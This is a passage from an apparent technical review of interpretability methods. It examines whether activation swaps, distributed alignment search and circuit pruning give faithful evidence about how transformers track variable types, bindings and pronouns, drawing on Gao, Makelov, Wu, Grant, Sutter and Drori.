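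The choice of source matters because a prompt with `current = ""` and `total = set()` would supply the same labels, but its own answer is `+=`, so the model might just be copying that answer. With the source above, leaked type information couldn't explain a success either. If the layer-4 head's output carried some information about the type as well as the name, it would bring "set" along with the label `current` and push the model towards `.add`, which could make the exchange fail.

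| Test | Two-step account | Most recent type | Type at a later mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| One variable, edit the prompt to `current = ""` | `+=` | `+=` | `+=` |
| One variable, value swap | `+=` | `+=` | `.add` |
| One variable, name swap | `.add` becomes less likely | `.add` | `.add` |
| Two variables, string defined last, no swap | `.add` | `+=` | `.add` |
| Two variables, name exchange | `+=` | `.add` | `.add` |
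| Two variables, exchange of names and values | `.add` | `+=` | `.add` |

### Which swaps separate the accounts

Editing the prompt can't distinguish between the hypotheses, because every hypothesis that gets both prompts right predicts the same flip. Swapping the whole vector at `set()` before the first layer has the same effect as editing the prompt, so it can't distinguish between them either. The value swap is slightly more informative. If the answer flips, the layer-6 head reads the type at the definition and not at a later mention, but it could still be attending to that position because it holds the most recent type.

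The name swap should affect the model only if the two-step account is right. However, the account predicts only a weaker preference for `.add` here, not a new answer, and general damage could also weaken that preference. The size of the drop is also hard to predict because this model has attention sinks, which let a head give most of its attention to nothing when no key matches. The layer-6 head might then add almost no information about the type, and the answer would depend on other things, such as a built-in table of which tokens usually follow `current`.

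The name exchange should reverse the answer under the two-step account and leave it unchanged under both rivals. Suppose the three accounts start out equally likely, a predicted flip occurs 90 per cent of the time, and an unpredicted one occurs 10 per cent of the time. The probability of the two-step account is then:

| Observed flip | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| After editing the prompt | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9) | 33% |
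| After the value swap | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) | 47% |
| After the name exchange | 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) | 82% |
| After both swaps, in separate runs | 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.09 + 0.01) | 89% |

But when only two answers are possible, a model damaged by the exchange might often reverse its answer by accident. If that happened half the time, a single success would raise the probability only to 47 per cent, no more than the value swap does.

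The last row of the table of predictions is a control for this. The intervention in that row also copies the values that the layer-6 head reads at the two type tokens from the source run. The label `current` and the type "set" are then together again on the first line, so the answer should return to `.add`. If the exchange had worked by damaging the model, this larger intervention should do more damage. Feng and Steinhardt's binding experiments had the same design, and the original answers did return.

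The predictions for the second rival depend on when the type reaches the later mention. If it arrives after layer 4, through a head that matches the stored names, the exchange will reverse the answer under this account too. Only the value swap would then distinguish it from the two-step account. No single swap in the table rules out every version of both rivals, but the value swap and the exchange together come close.

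### Outside the task distribution

Gao and colleagues found the circuit on prompts where only one variable changes type, and that variable is always called `current`. The two-variable prompts and the source prompt for the name swap are outside that distribution. A related task, `set_or_string`, uses many names but still tests the model on a single variable that is either a set or a string.

Researchers should therefore first check that the unaltered model predicts `.add` on both two-variable prompts. If it predicts `+=` when the string comes last, it may be following the most recent type, and the exchange is hardly worth running. If it gets both prompts right but the exchange fails, the two-step account could still be correct for one variable, because the model may use other heads to keep two variables apart. A successful exchange would show that the account holds for prompts that weren't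 used to find the circuit.

The exchange also creates a conflict inside the model, because the layer-4 head now labels the string `current`, but the token before the equals sign on that line is still `total`, and other heads can attend to it. A useful comparison is an ordinary run on a prompt where `current` is the string and `total` is the set. If the two-step account is complete, the layer-6 head should attend to the same line in both runs, and the later layers should behave similarly.

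### No published results for these swaps

Nobody seems to have published results for the value swap, the name swap or the name exchange on this circuit. Some of the manual patching that Gao and colleagues mention may have been value swaps, but they don't say so. The guide to their code describes a visualiser that shows each node's activations and the effect of ablating it, but lists no swap experiments. The model's download page, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, lists none either.

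Anyone could run these swaps, since the weights are public and the code can record the activation of every node. The swaps are also unusually precise in the sparse model, because the circuit already specifies which heads and channels to change. In an ordinary transformer, a researcher would have to search for the directions that hold a name, for instance with DAS, and a swap might succeed because of the search even if the hypothesis were wrong.

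### Steering the type of a quotation mark

The closest experiment in the paper is a kind of value swap involving quotation marks. To close a string, a sparse model uses one channel to classify the opening mark as single or double and an attention head to copy that information to the end. Gao and colleagues wanted to know whether they could use such a channel to control an ordinary, dense model.

They trained a four-layer sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. They then prompted the dense model with a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they measured how much the classifying channel differed between the double-quoted version and a single-quoted one. The bridge translated this difference into a change in the dense model's activations. They applied the change at strengths from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full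 difference), and the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quotation mark rose steeply.

They repeated the experiment with a channel that marks lines beginning with `if`, `while` or `except`, which should end in a colon. On a prompt ending in `return True`, they moved this channel towards its value for `while True`. The dense model became more likely to write a colon instead of starting a new line, but the effect was weaker.

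A channel identified in one model has the expected effect in another, which is impressive, although the researchers had trained the sparse model to match the dense one. As a test of an algorithm, the experiment has the same weakness as the plain flip from `.add` to `+=`. The model would write a single quotation mark on the single-quoted prompt anyway, so any account in which the channel affects the choice predicts the result.

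### Names and numbers in symbolic programs

The nearest published equivalent of the name swap comes from Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* They trained a 12-layer transformer with 37.8 million parameters on programs of 16 assignments and a final question. A shortened example is:

```
b = 8
q = b
z = q
#z:
```

The answer is 8, which the model can find by following the chain from `z` to `q` to `b`. Chains had up to four steps, and the programs also contained irrelevant assignments. The model reached more than 99.9 per cent accuracy on new programs.

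To trace the number through the network, Wu and colleagues changed the 8 to another digit in the source prompt and swapped the residual stream at one token and layer at a time. In most programs, the number moved along the chain from the right-hand side of one line to the right-hand side of the next. But when the number was on the first line, it often went straight to the end of the prompt in the earliest layers.

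The direct route came from a shortcut the model had learned early in training. For a long period it guessed the number on the first or second line, with 56 per cent accuracy. It later learned to follow chains but kept the first-line shortcut. In programs much shorter or longer than those it had trained on, accuracy fell sharply when the answer was on the first line and stayed high when it was further down. A model that is almost always right can therefore still use a crude rule for some prompts. The type-tracking model could use a similar shortcut, such as choosing the most recent type, so it is worth running the swap with the variables in both orders.

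Wu and colleagues also tested where the model stores names. They suspected that the token after each equals sign separately stores the number and the name of the variable on the left. Gao and colleagues' circuit similarly stores the name at the `set()` or `""` token. Wu and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations entering layer 6 to find 10 directions that predict the number and 26 that predict the name, then swapped each group by itself. The swaps succeeded 92 per cent of the time for numbers and 87 per cent for names.

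This is good evidence that a transformer can store a name at a value and use it later. Whether it is also evidence against rival algorithms is less clear, because the paper doesn't state which answer counted as a success after a name swap. If the source run would have given that answer anyway, the test was weaker than a swap whose predicted answer differs from what either run gives on its own.

### Asking for a variable of a given type

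In the request-patching study, Variengien and Winsor included a test on Python code with three distinct answers. Their prompts define classes such as `Rectangle` and `Circle`, functions with type hints that state what kind of object they accept, and several variables. Each prompt ends with an unfinished call such as `print(calculate_area(`, and the model has to supply a variable of the right type. This reverses Gao and colleagues' task, because the model is given a type and has to find a variable name.

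Two of their example prompts show how the swap works:

| Run | Rectangle | Circle | Unfinished call | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | `K` | `P` | `calculate_area(` | `K` |
| Source | `W` | `D` | `calculate_circumference(` | `D` |
| Base after the swap | `K` | `P` | `calculate_area(` | `P` |

The researchers copied the residual stream at the last token. If it encodes that a circle is needed but not yet which variable is one, the model should select the circle from the base prompt's variables and answer `P`. They report that the method works robustly on every task except induction, in all the models that can do the task, so this includes the type-hint task. They show per-task results only in a plot.

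`P` is a combined answer, so it is much better evidence than a flip between two answers. But the test covers only the request at the end of the prompt, so it doesn't show whether the definitions store names at types, types at names, or both in some other form. The equivalent in the set-or-string task would be to take the last token's activation, just before layer 6, from a prompt that ends in `total` and insert it into one that ends in `current`. The model should then answer for `total`.

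In *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026) used patching on Python code to find where information travels, without testing a particular algorithm. They wrote 45 sets of short functions in which a comment or name could contradict the code, for instance by mentioning even numbers when the code selects odd ones. The four models they tested, each with seven or eight billion parameters, often followed the misleading words. When the models predicted a function's output, the relevant information passed from the changed words through a few intermediate tokens to the end of the prompt.

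Misleading variable names could also affect the swap. Python programmers often write `total +=`, so the name `total` may lead the model to predict `+=` whatever the variable's type. Each name should appear equally often with each type, and the prompts should include questions about both types.

### More possible answers

The set-or-string task has only two answers, so three accounts can't each have their own. Gur-Arieh and colleagues avoided this problem in English sentences. Their base prompt states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. In the source prompt, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. After a swap of the residual stream at the last token, each account predicts a different answer:

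| What the last token carries | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | tea |
| The position of the right pair (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |

"Pie" is also the source run's answer, so this swap can't distinguish a pointer from a finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues ran a separate test for that. They found all three mechanisms at work. In lists of 20 groups, each linking three items instead of two, a small Gemma model relied on position at the beginning and end of the list, but position explained only about 20 per cent of its answers in the middle. A combination of the three mechanisms predicted the model's next-token probabilities with 95 per cent agreement. If they had tested only position, and only on short lists, they could easily have concluded that position was the whole explanation.

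A Python version could add lists, which take `.append`, and dictionaries, which take `.update`. With four variables of different types, the most recent type, the type with the matching label and the original answer could all differ. But such prompts would be even less like the ones on which Gao and colleagues found the circuit.

Another way to distinguish between the accounts is to swap only where a head attends. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) used stories about objects in boxes and copied the attention weights of a group of heads from a source run into a base run, leaving the information at each position unchanged. When the source prompt required the model to attend to a different position, the logit of the object at that position in the base prompt rose by 6.79. When the source had different objects but the same layout,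 the logit of the source's object rose by only 0.26. So these heads select a position and barely transfer the object itself.

The same test would suit the layer-6 head. Making it attend to the other variable's definition should change the answer, but if the answer stayed the same, the result would be harder to interpret. In Pythia-2.8b, Variengien and Winsor changed the attention weights of every head to match a different question about the same story, and the model gave the predicted answer an average probability of only 0.14. Swapping the whole residual stream at the last token raised it to 0.69. They suspect that when only the attention changes, later MLP layers can still read the original question and suppress an answer that doesn't fit it.

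## The case against trusting a successful swap

Suppose the name exchange made the model write `+=`, as the two-step account predicts. A sceptic could accept that result and still reject the account, because a circuit hypothesis describes the unaltered model and the result comes from an altered one. The swap may have put the network into a state that no prompt produces. The network still produces an output in such a state, but training shaped its outputs only for states that occurred during training. In some other states, the output will match the prediction for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. If the researcher searched for a swap that gives the predicted answer, the search may have found one of those states.

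The force of this objection depends on how the researcher chose what to swap.

### Learning what to swap

Swapping heads or neurons works best when each variable has its own components, but networks often spread a variable over many neurons that each help represent other things too. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network trained on the earlier task of comparing two pairs of objects. Researchers found no set of neurons that represented the comparison of a single pair. They did find directions that represented it after rotating the activation space, which means describing the same vectors with new axes.

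Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such a rotation:

1. Choose a high-level model, a layer, a token position and the number of directions to swap, k.
2. Run the base and source prompts, and use the current rotation to express both activations in new coordinates.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the base activation with those of the source activation.
4. Rotate the result back, insert it into the base run and let the model finish.
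5. Adjust the rotation so that the answer predicted by the high-level model becomes more probable. The model's own weights stay fixed.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 on many pairs, then measure interchange intervention accuracy on new ones.

For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

new activation = A(x) + (v · A(x′) − v · A(x)) v

The product v · A(x) measures how far the activation extends along v. The swap replaces the base activation's value along v with the source's and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

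The problem comes from step 5, which rewards any direction that produces the predicted answer, whether or not the model uses that direction on ordinary prompts.

### A direction that works although the model doesn't use it

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a direction can arise. Here is their construction applied to the Python example. A layer has two neurons. The first is 1 when the variable is a set and −1 when it is a string, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the answer, but it is 0 on every prompt. The model's real mechanism bypasses this layer and contributes T, which is 1 for a set and −1 for a string:

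logit of `.add` − logit of `+=` = T + 2 × second neuron

The base prompt has a set, so the layer's activation is (1, 0). The source prompt has a string, so its activation is (−1, 0). Now swap along the sum of the two neurons' directions, v = (1/√2, 1/√2). The base extends 1/√2 along v and the source −1/√2, a difference of −√2, so

new activation = (1, 0) − √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (0, −1)

The second neuron is now −1, a value that no prompt produces. The logit difference becomes 1 − 2 = −1, and the model writes `+=`.

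| What is swapped | Activation afterwards | Logit difference | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | 1 | `.add` |
| First neuron | (−1, 0) | 1 | `.add` |
| Second neuron | (1, 0) | 1 | `.add` |
| Both neurons | (−1, 0) | 1 | `.add` |
| The direction v | (0, −1) | −1 | `+=` |

The first neuron carries information about the type, and the second can influence the answer. They are unconnected in the unaltered model, but the swap connects them. This can be detected because swapping part of the layer has a larger effect than swapping all of it.

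Makelov and colleagues expect these directions to be common in MLP layers. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in the layer's activation space have no effect on later layers. Activations can still easily vary with the prompt along some of these dimensions.

They tested this on the indirect object task. One variable in that circuit is whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause. The model uses it to direct the Name Movers' attention, and a successful swap makes the model give the wrong name. They used DAS to learn one direction for this variable in the layer-8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little. In the table, a fall of 100 per cent means the model no longer prefers either name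 on average.

| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus the part later layers ignore | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus the part the Name Movers ignore | 127.5% | 63.1% |

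The MLP direction behaves like v in the invented example. Most of its effect disappears without the ignored part, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthens the right answer. Overfitting doesn't explain the direction's effect, because the test prompts used new names, objects and sentence templates. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after they replaced the layer's weights with random ones.

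The residual stream direction passes the same checks, and its cosine similarity to the direction that most affects the Name Movers' attention is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for a random direction. The residual stream is a safer place to look because everything earlier layers compute at that position has to pass through it, so the real mechanism can't bypass the swap.

Swapping activations along learned directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL could also make the model misstate facts, such as placing the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again vanished when Makelov and colleagues removed the ignored part of the direction or swapped the whole layer's activations. They think this explains why a well-known method for editing facts works even in layers that don't seem to store them.

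### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, agree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that this geometry is common but deny that it is an illusion. When the input changes, activations usually move in many directions at once, and some of these directions don't affect later layers. A genuine representation can therefore also have a part that doesn't affect later layers.

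Wu and colleagues' main example is a toy network from Makelov and colleagues that copies a number x. Its hidden activation is (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third, so the third neuron carries the number to the output. When Wu and colleagues removed the part of that neuron's direction that has no effect on the output, the swap kept only 20 per cent of its effect. Swapping from x = 1 to x = 5 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a genuine direction.

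The 20 per cent loss occurs only if what remains of the direction isn't rescaled to length 1. It is shorter than 1, so the swap formula moves the activation too little. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling, as Makelov and colleagues' code does, would make the loss even larger, but the formula then gives an output of 5, with no loss. The misleading direction also keeps its full effect after rescaling, so the test can't separate the two directions in this network. Wu and colleagues are therefore right to doubt the test here, though not for the reason they give.

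Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, because a different choice of axes makes the misleading direction the one that carries the signal. They argue that in a real transformer, this change of axes would have to mix an MLP layer's neurons with the residual stream that bypasses them. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether the boundaries between components matter. They matter for a circuit hypothesis, which is a claim about specific components. If a swap works only by connecting an MLP layer to a signal that bypasses it, the swap is not evidence that the layer belongs to the circuit.

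Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction changed 4.2 per cent of answers in a model that gets 91.6 per cent right, which they read as a failure to find anything. They add that the fall in logit difference can exaggerate an effect, since a drop in probability from 50.5 to 50.25 per cent cuts the logit difference by about half. But GPT-2 small starts with odds of about 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7 per cent fall in logit difference leaves roughly 6 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one component, but it is seldom enough to change the answer, so anyone judging by accuracy alone would have rejected the direction.

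Their criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and many directions could fit one pair without working on any other pair. The corresponding high-level model also just returns the source's answer.

### Divergence, harmless and harmful

No prompt produces the activation (0, −1) in the Python example. Grant and colleagues ask how often swaps create such states and when they matter. Their earlier disc example is the extreme case, with the swapped point √2·r from the centre. In general, if the two natural points are (u₁, u₂) and (v₁, v₂), measured from the centre, the swapped point (u₁, v₂) lies outside the disc whenever u₁² + v₂² > r².

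Suppose that swapping coordinates between natural activations never leads outside the set of natural activations. Then we can build any combination of values that the coordinates take individually within the set. We start from a natural activation with the first value we want, swap in the second value from another natural activation, then the third, and so on. Every step stays inside the set, so the set must contain every such combination. Among shapes without gaps or dents, only a box aligned with the axes does, so for any other such shape, some swaps lead outside the set.

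In Grant and colleagues' tests, three methods moved activations unusually far: adding the average difference between two groups of activations (as in the binding experiments), replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and using a version of DAS that also learns how many directions to swap. The researchers measured the shift with the earth mover's distance, the average distance points in one cloud must travel to form the other.

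Such divergence can be harmless. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and δ is a change for which Wδ = 0, then W(h + δ) = Wh, and the change has no effect on later steps. Divergence can also be harmless in a direction that later layers use. If they use only the sign of a coordinate, changing that coordinate from 2 to 5 may create a combination of values that no prompt produces, but the output stays the same.

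An intervention becomes harmful when it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues give the example of a small network with three units, each of which outputs zero unless its input is positive. The network classifies an input as class A if the units' outputs add up to more than zero. Two inputs belong to class A and two to class B. The intervention adds the average difference between the classes to each class B activation.

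| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second class A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either class B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B input, altered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B input, altered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both interventions produce "class A", with totals that also occur naturally. But the first works only through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. A researcher who recorded only the answers, or even the totals, would judge the two interventions equally successful. In an extended version of the network, the same altered activation gives the expected answer in some contexts but pushes the network towards a third class in others, so a test in one context could miss this side effect.

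### Why harm depends on the claim

The same swap can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. Take the direction v in the Python example:

- "Changing the activation along v can make the model write `+=`" is true, and the swap proves it. Someone who wants to steer the model may need nothing more.
- "The model uses v to track types in ordinary code" is false, although the swap gives exactly the answer it predicts.

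Whether a divergence is harmful also depends on how detailed the claim is. A change in activations can alter individual terms of a matrix multiplication without affecting the result, because the alterations cancel out. Such a change is harmless to a claim about the layer's output but harmful to one about what single neurons contribute. Researchers may even make it on purpose, to check that a direction has no effect on later layers. Grant and colleagues conclude that no list of harmless divergences can cover every claim, and they offer no general method for recognising harmful ones.

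Their partial remedy is to train DAS to stay closer to natural activations. For each swap, they collect natural activations from prompts where the high-level model's variables have the values they should have after the swap. They average these into a target and penalise the swapped activation for differing from it in position or angle:

total loss = DAS loss + ε × distance from the target

In a seven-billion-parameter language model, small values of ε reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. A second version applies the penalty only along the directions DAS swaps, and replaces the usual DAS loss. In a small artificial task, it cut the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99 per cent. The learned directions also transferred better to classes left out of training.

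The penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't target them, so a small divergence can still activate one. The choice of natural activations to use as the target also depends on the hypothesis. If the hypothesis groups prompts that the model processes differently, the average of their activations may itself be unnatural.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

DAS permits only rotations. Some variables may not lie along straight directions, which is a reason to allow more flexible mappings. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without any limit on flexibility, a successful match means nothing. Any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that meets five conditions:

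- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all finite texts can.
- Different inputs give different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to assign some to each variable of the algorithm.
- The network gives the right answers.

Roughly, the second condition means that an activation always identifies its input. A swap in the new coordinates then creates a combination that the mapping can send to any activation, including one that gives the predicted answer. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. The mapping therefore works like a lookup table, and the swap can succeed regardless of the algorithm the network uses.

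Sutter and colleagues' experiments show that computers can learn such mappings in practice. They trained a small network to compare two pairs of objects. When they used rotations, accuracy for a pair's comparison fell sharply in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the result. When they used non-linear mappings, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. It exceeded 80 per cent even in networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50 per cent.

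They also used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task. The high-level model had one variable, the order in which the names appear. The most flexible mappings reached nearly 100 per cent on models that had received no training at all. An untrained model contains no algorithm for finding indirect objects, so the mapping must have supplied it. These mappings also worked well on the two smallest models after training, which never learned the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only late in the largest model's training, and their match improved roughly as the model's own performance did.

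The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but doesn't guarantee that it will work on inputs outside the training data. When the training and test prompts used different names, accuracy was low. The mappings also failed on one of the algorithms for comparing pairs, in which the network copies the first object, probably because the mappings weren't flexible enough.

Geiger and colleagues reply that a claim about which algorithm a system implements makes sense only relative to a suitable class of permitted mappings. Philosophers raised a similar problem decades ago. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that, if implementation is defined loosely enough, almost any physical system carries out almost any computation. The usual answer has been to require a closer match between the system and the computation, such as the right causal relations between parts. Sutter and colleagues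 show that swaps alone are not a strict enough requirement.

Restricting the mappings to rotations is reasonable because the next layer first multiplies the activation by a matrix, which makes information along a straight direction easy to extract. Researchers have found many variables stored this way in language models, and in 2025 Geiger and colleagues knew of no proven exception in a large pretrained model. However, small recurrent networks can store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, so the restriction could cause researchers to miss a real mechanism. Geiger and colleagues suggest judging mappings by how well the resulting explanations generalise and predict.

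### Linear mappings can mislead too

Restricting the mapping to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers one direction that separates two groups of inputs and another that controls some output. If the groups are far enough apart compared with the spread within each, an invertible linear mapping can always join the two directions, even if the model never connects them. The same holds for rotations under stricter conditions. Makelov and colleagues' construction is a special case. In the general case, the controlling direction can also vary on ordinary prompts, so the altered activation may look natural.

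One experiment tested a rule that no competent speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "the woman next to the counter are". In Pythia-1b, a learned mapping let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The mapping was only slightly more flexible than a rotation, with a linear step added for two coordinates.

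The second experiment tested a more plausible variable, the carried 1 in two-digit addition, for which ordinary DAS had scored at most 65 per cent in Llama-3.1. The new mapping could change the model's answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81 by swapping in "no carry" from another sum. But removing the two directions the mapping used only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of directions left it at about 99.1. A backup mechanism could have hidden some of the damage, but the model doesn't depend on these directions to add.

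A map of the two coordinates gave further evidence. For a genuine variable such as grammatical number, ordinary plural prompts lie in the region where the model writes plural verbs. The map for the carried 1 instead showed the inputs separating along one diagonal and the outputs changing along the other.

### How far the objections reach

These results count more heavily against some swaps than others. Replacing the whole activation of a head chosen in advance requires no fitted parameters, so no learned mapping can introduce an algorithm the model doesn't use. The inserted vector also comes from a real run, so the swap can't combine an ignored direction with a dormant one inside the head. Choosing the best of GPT-2 small's 144 heads is a search, but a far smaller one than in DAS, which fits 768 numbers to choose one direction in the residual stream.

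Even swapping a component's whole activation can make it conflict with other components in ways that no prompt would produce. Swapping the entire residual stream at one position removes such conflicts within that position, but it can still conflict with activations at earlier positions.

| Problem | Possible with a whole activation at a fixed site? | Can it succeed on new prompts? | What could expose it |
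|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored direction joined to a dormant one | Not within the site | Yes | Swapping the whole component |
| Unnatural combination of components | Yes | Yes | Checking whether later units behave as in ordinary runs |
| Mapping that supplies the algorithm | No | Sometimes | New names, or the same search on an untrained model |
| Unrelated directions joined by a linear mapping | No | Yes | Removing the directions from ordinary runs |

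Testing a learned direction on new prompts is therefore necessary but not sufficient. Such tests often reveal a lookup table, but the misleading MLP direction in GPT-2 small passed.

Comparing the effect of swapping a direction with that of swapping its whole component is more informative, although it can lead researchers to reject a genuine variable. A component might hold a variable in two places whose effects normally cancel out, so that swapping everything changes nothing. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that this happens in every MLP layer where such a direction exists. Still, a component can hold information even when swapping all of it has no net effect.

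*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* found that DAS often used hidden pathways that the researchers had planted. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, however, successful swaps almost never depended on unusual activity in later neurons.

The name exchange is a safer kind of swap because it moves a head's whole output at positions fixed beforehand, but each new label still conflicts with the variable name on its line. Researchers using DAS to find the label in an ordinary transformer would also have to show that the model uses it without intervention.

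## Do wrong circuits pass ablation tests?

A learned swap can succeed just because it was trained to produce the predicted answer, even if the circuit hypothesis is wrong. Pruning a model to find a circuit carries a similar risk. Gao and colleagues expect a wrong circuit to pass a mean-ablation test only in exceptional cases, but critics respond that pruning searches for circuits that pass, so it can find those exceptions.

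Gao and colleagues' method minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node it keeps. The task loss depends only on the probability of the right token, not on the unpruned model's own answers. A circuit that reaches the right token in a way the model never does therefore scores as well as one that copies the model.

### A replication on simple stories

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer transformers trained on a dataset called SimpleStories. One task was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The others were a simplified indirect object task and a choice between a question mark and a full stop. The main result largely held up. On the pronoun and indirect object tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the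 three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

Drori then replaced the right answers in the pronoun task with nonsensical ones. The pruned model had to write "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". Pruning still brought the loss below 0.05, a probability of about 95 per cent for the required word, with only about 30 nodes. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

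The model presumably represents gender to choose pronouns, and the search can connect that information to other words in an enormous number of ways. If a model had 10,000 nodes, there would be more than 10⁸⁷ sets of 30. The difference between 10 and 30 nodes is somewhat reassuring and gives a useful baseline. A small circuit for a real task is evidence of a real mechanism only if nonsense tasks need clearly larger circuits.

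*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) warns that pruning with zero or mean ablation might learn a new solution instead of finding the model's own. It recommends filling the ablated nodes with activations from a prompt that calls for the wrong answer, so that everything outside the circuit pushes the output toward that answer.

### Nodes that change their meaning

Drori also compared what individual nodes did before and after pruning. In one circuit for the pronoun task, a single attention head moves the gender information to the end of the prompt. In the original model, this head attends strongly to the name. The pruned circuit contains none of the query or key nodes that the head uses to find the name, so the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the head's remaining value nodes respond strongly to names and hardly at all to anything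 else.

Three other nodes took on different roles:

- One node was positive on male names in the original model and near zero on female ones. After pruning, it was near zero on male names and negative on female ones.
- A second node distinguished the gender of the first name in the pruned model. In the original, its value at the end of the prompt didn't depend on the first name.
- A third node detected questions after pruning but not before.

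The first change is the mildest, because the node's activation is higher for male names in both models and later layers could get the same information from it. The other two are serious, because a description of those nodes based on the pruned model would be wrong about the original.

### Two rules that agree until the names change

Drori's most important test used the simplified indirect object task. In "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", the right continuation is "him", because it refers to Leo. The test had four steps:

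1. Prune the model using only prompts in which the two names have opposite genders.
2. Repeat this 100 times with different random starting points and data orders.
3. Keep the circuits with a loss below 0.15, which left 77.
4. Run those circuits, and the unpruned model, on prompts in which both names have the same gender.

At least two rules solve the training prompts. One gives the pronoun that matches the first name, and the other gives the pronoun that doesn't match the second name.

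| First name | Second name | Right answer | Match the first name | Oppose the second name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him | him |
| Rita | Alex | her | her | her |
| Leo | Alex | him | him | **her** |
| Rita | Mia | her | her | **him** |

No score on prompts like those in the first two rows can distinguish these rules. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) makes the general point that a circuit can compute a very different function from the model's and match it only on the sampled inputs.

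The unpruned model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 89 per cent on opposite-gender prompts and 81 per cent on same-gender ones, when only "him" and "her" were counted. Many of the 77 circuits scored close to zero on the same-gender prompts, as they would if they used the second rule. Drori concludes that the model must use the first rule and that pruning often produced circuits that use the second. Circuits pruned with different random seeds also behaved completely differently on the new prompts, although all had passed the same test.

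The model might use both rules a little. Suppose the first name contributes F to the logit difference and the second contributes S. The two add up on opposite-gender prompts and conflict on same-gender ones. Treating the average probabilities as if they came from a single typical prompt,

F + S = ln(0.89 / 0.11) = 2.09

F − S = ln(0.81 / 0.19) = 1.45

so F is about 1.77 and S about 0.32. On this rough estimate, the second rule could be a real but minor part of the model. A loss of 0.15 requires a logit difference of about 1.82, so a circuit that used only the second name would have to amplify its contribution almost sixfold.

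### Caveats and replies

Layer normalisation is one way that pruning can amplify a small contribution. It divides the residual stream by its overall size before each layer and before the output. Suppose 20 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer and the stream has size 10. After normalisation, their total contribution is 2 / 10 = 0.2. If pruning keeps only two of these nodes and the stream shrinks to size 1, their contribution is 0.2 / 1 = 0.2, the same as that of all 20 nodes before pruning.

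When Drori held the divisors at their values from the unpruned model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. In the model described above, these circuits also did better on same-gender prompts. To Drori's surprise, they did worse in a smaller model, so normalisation can't be the whole explanation.

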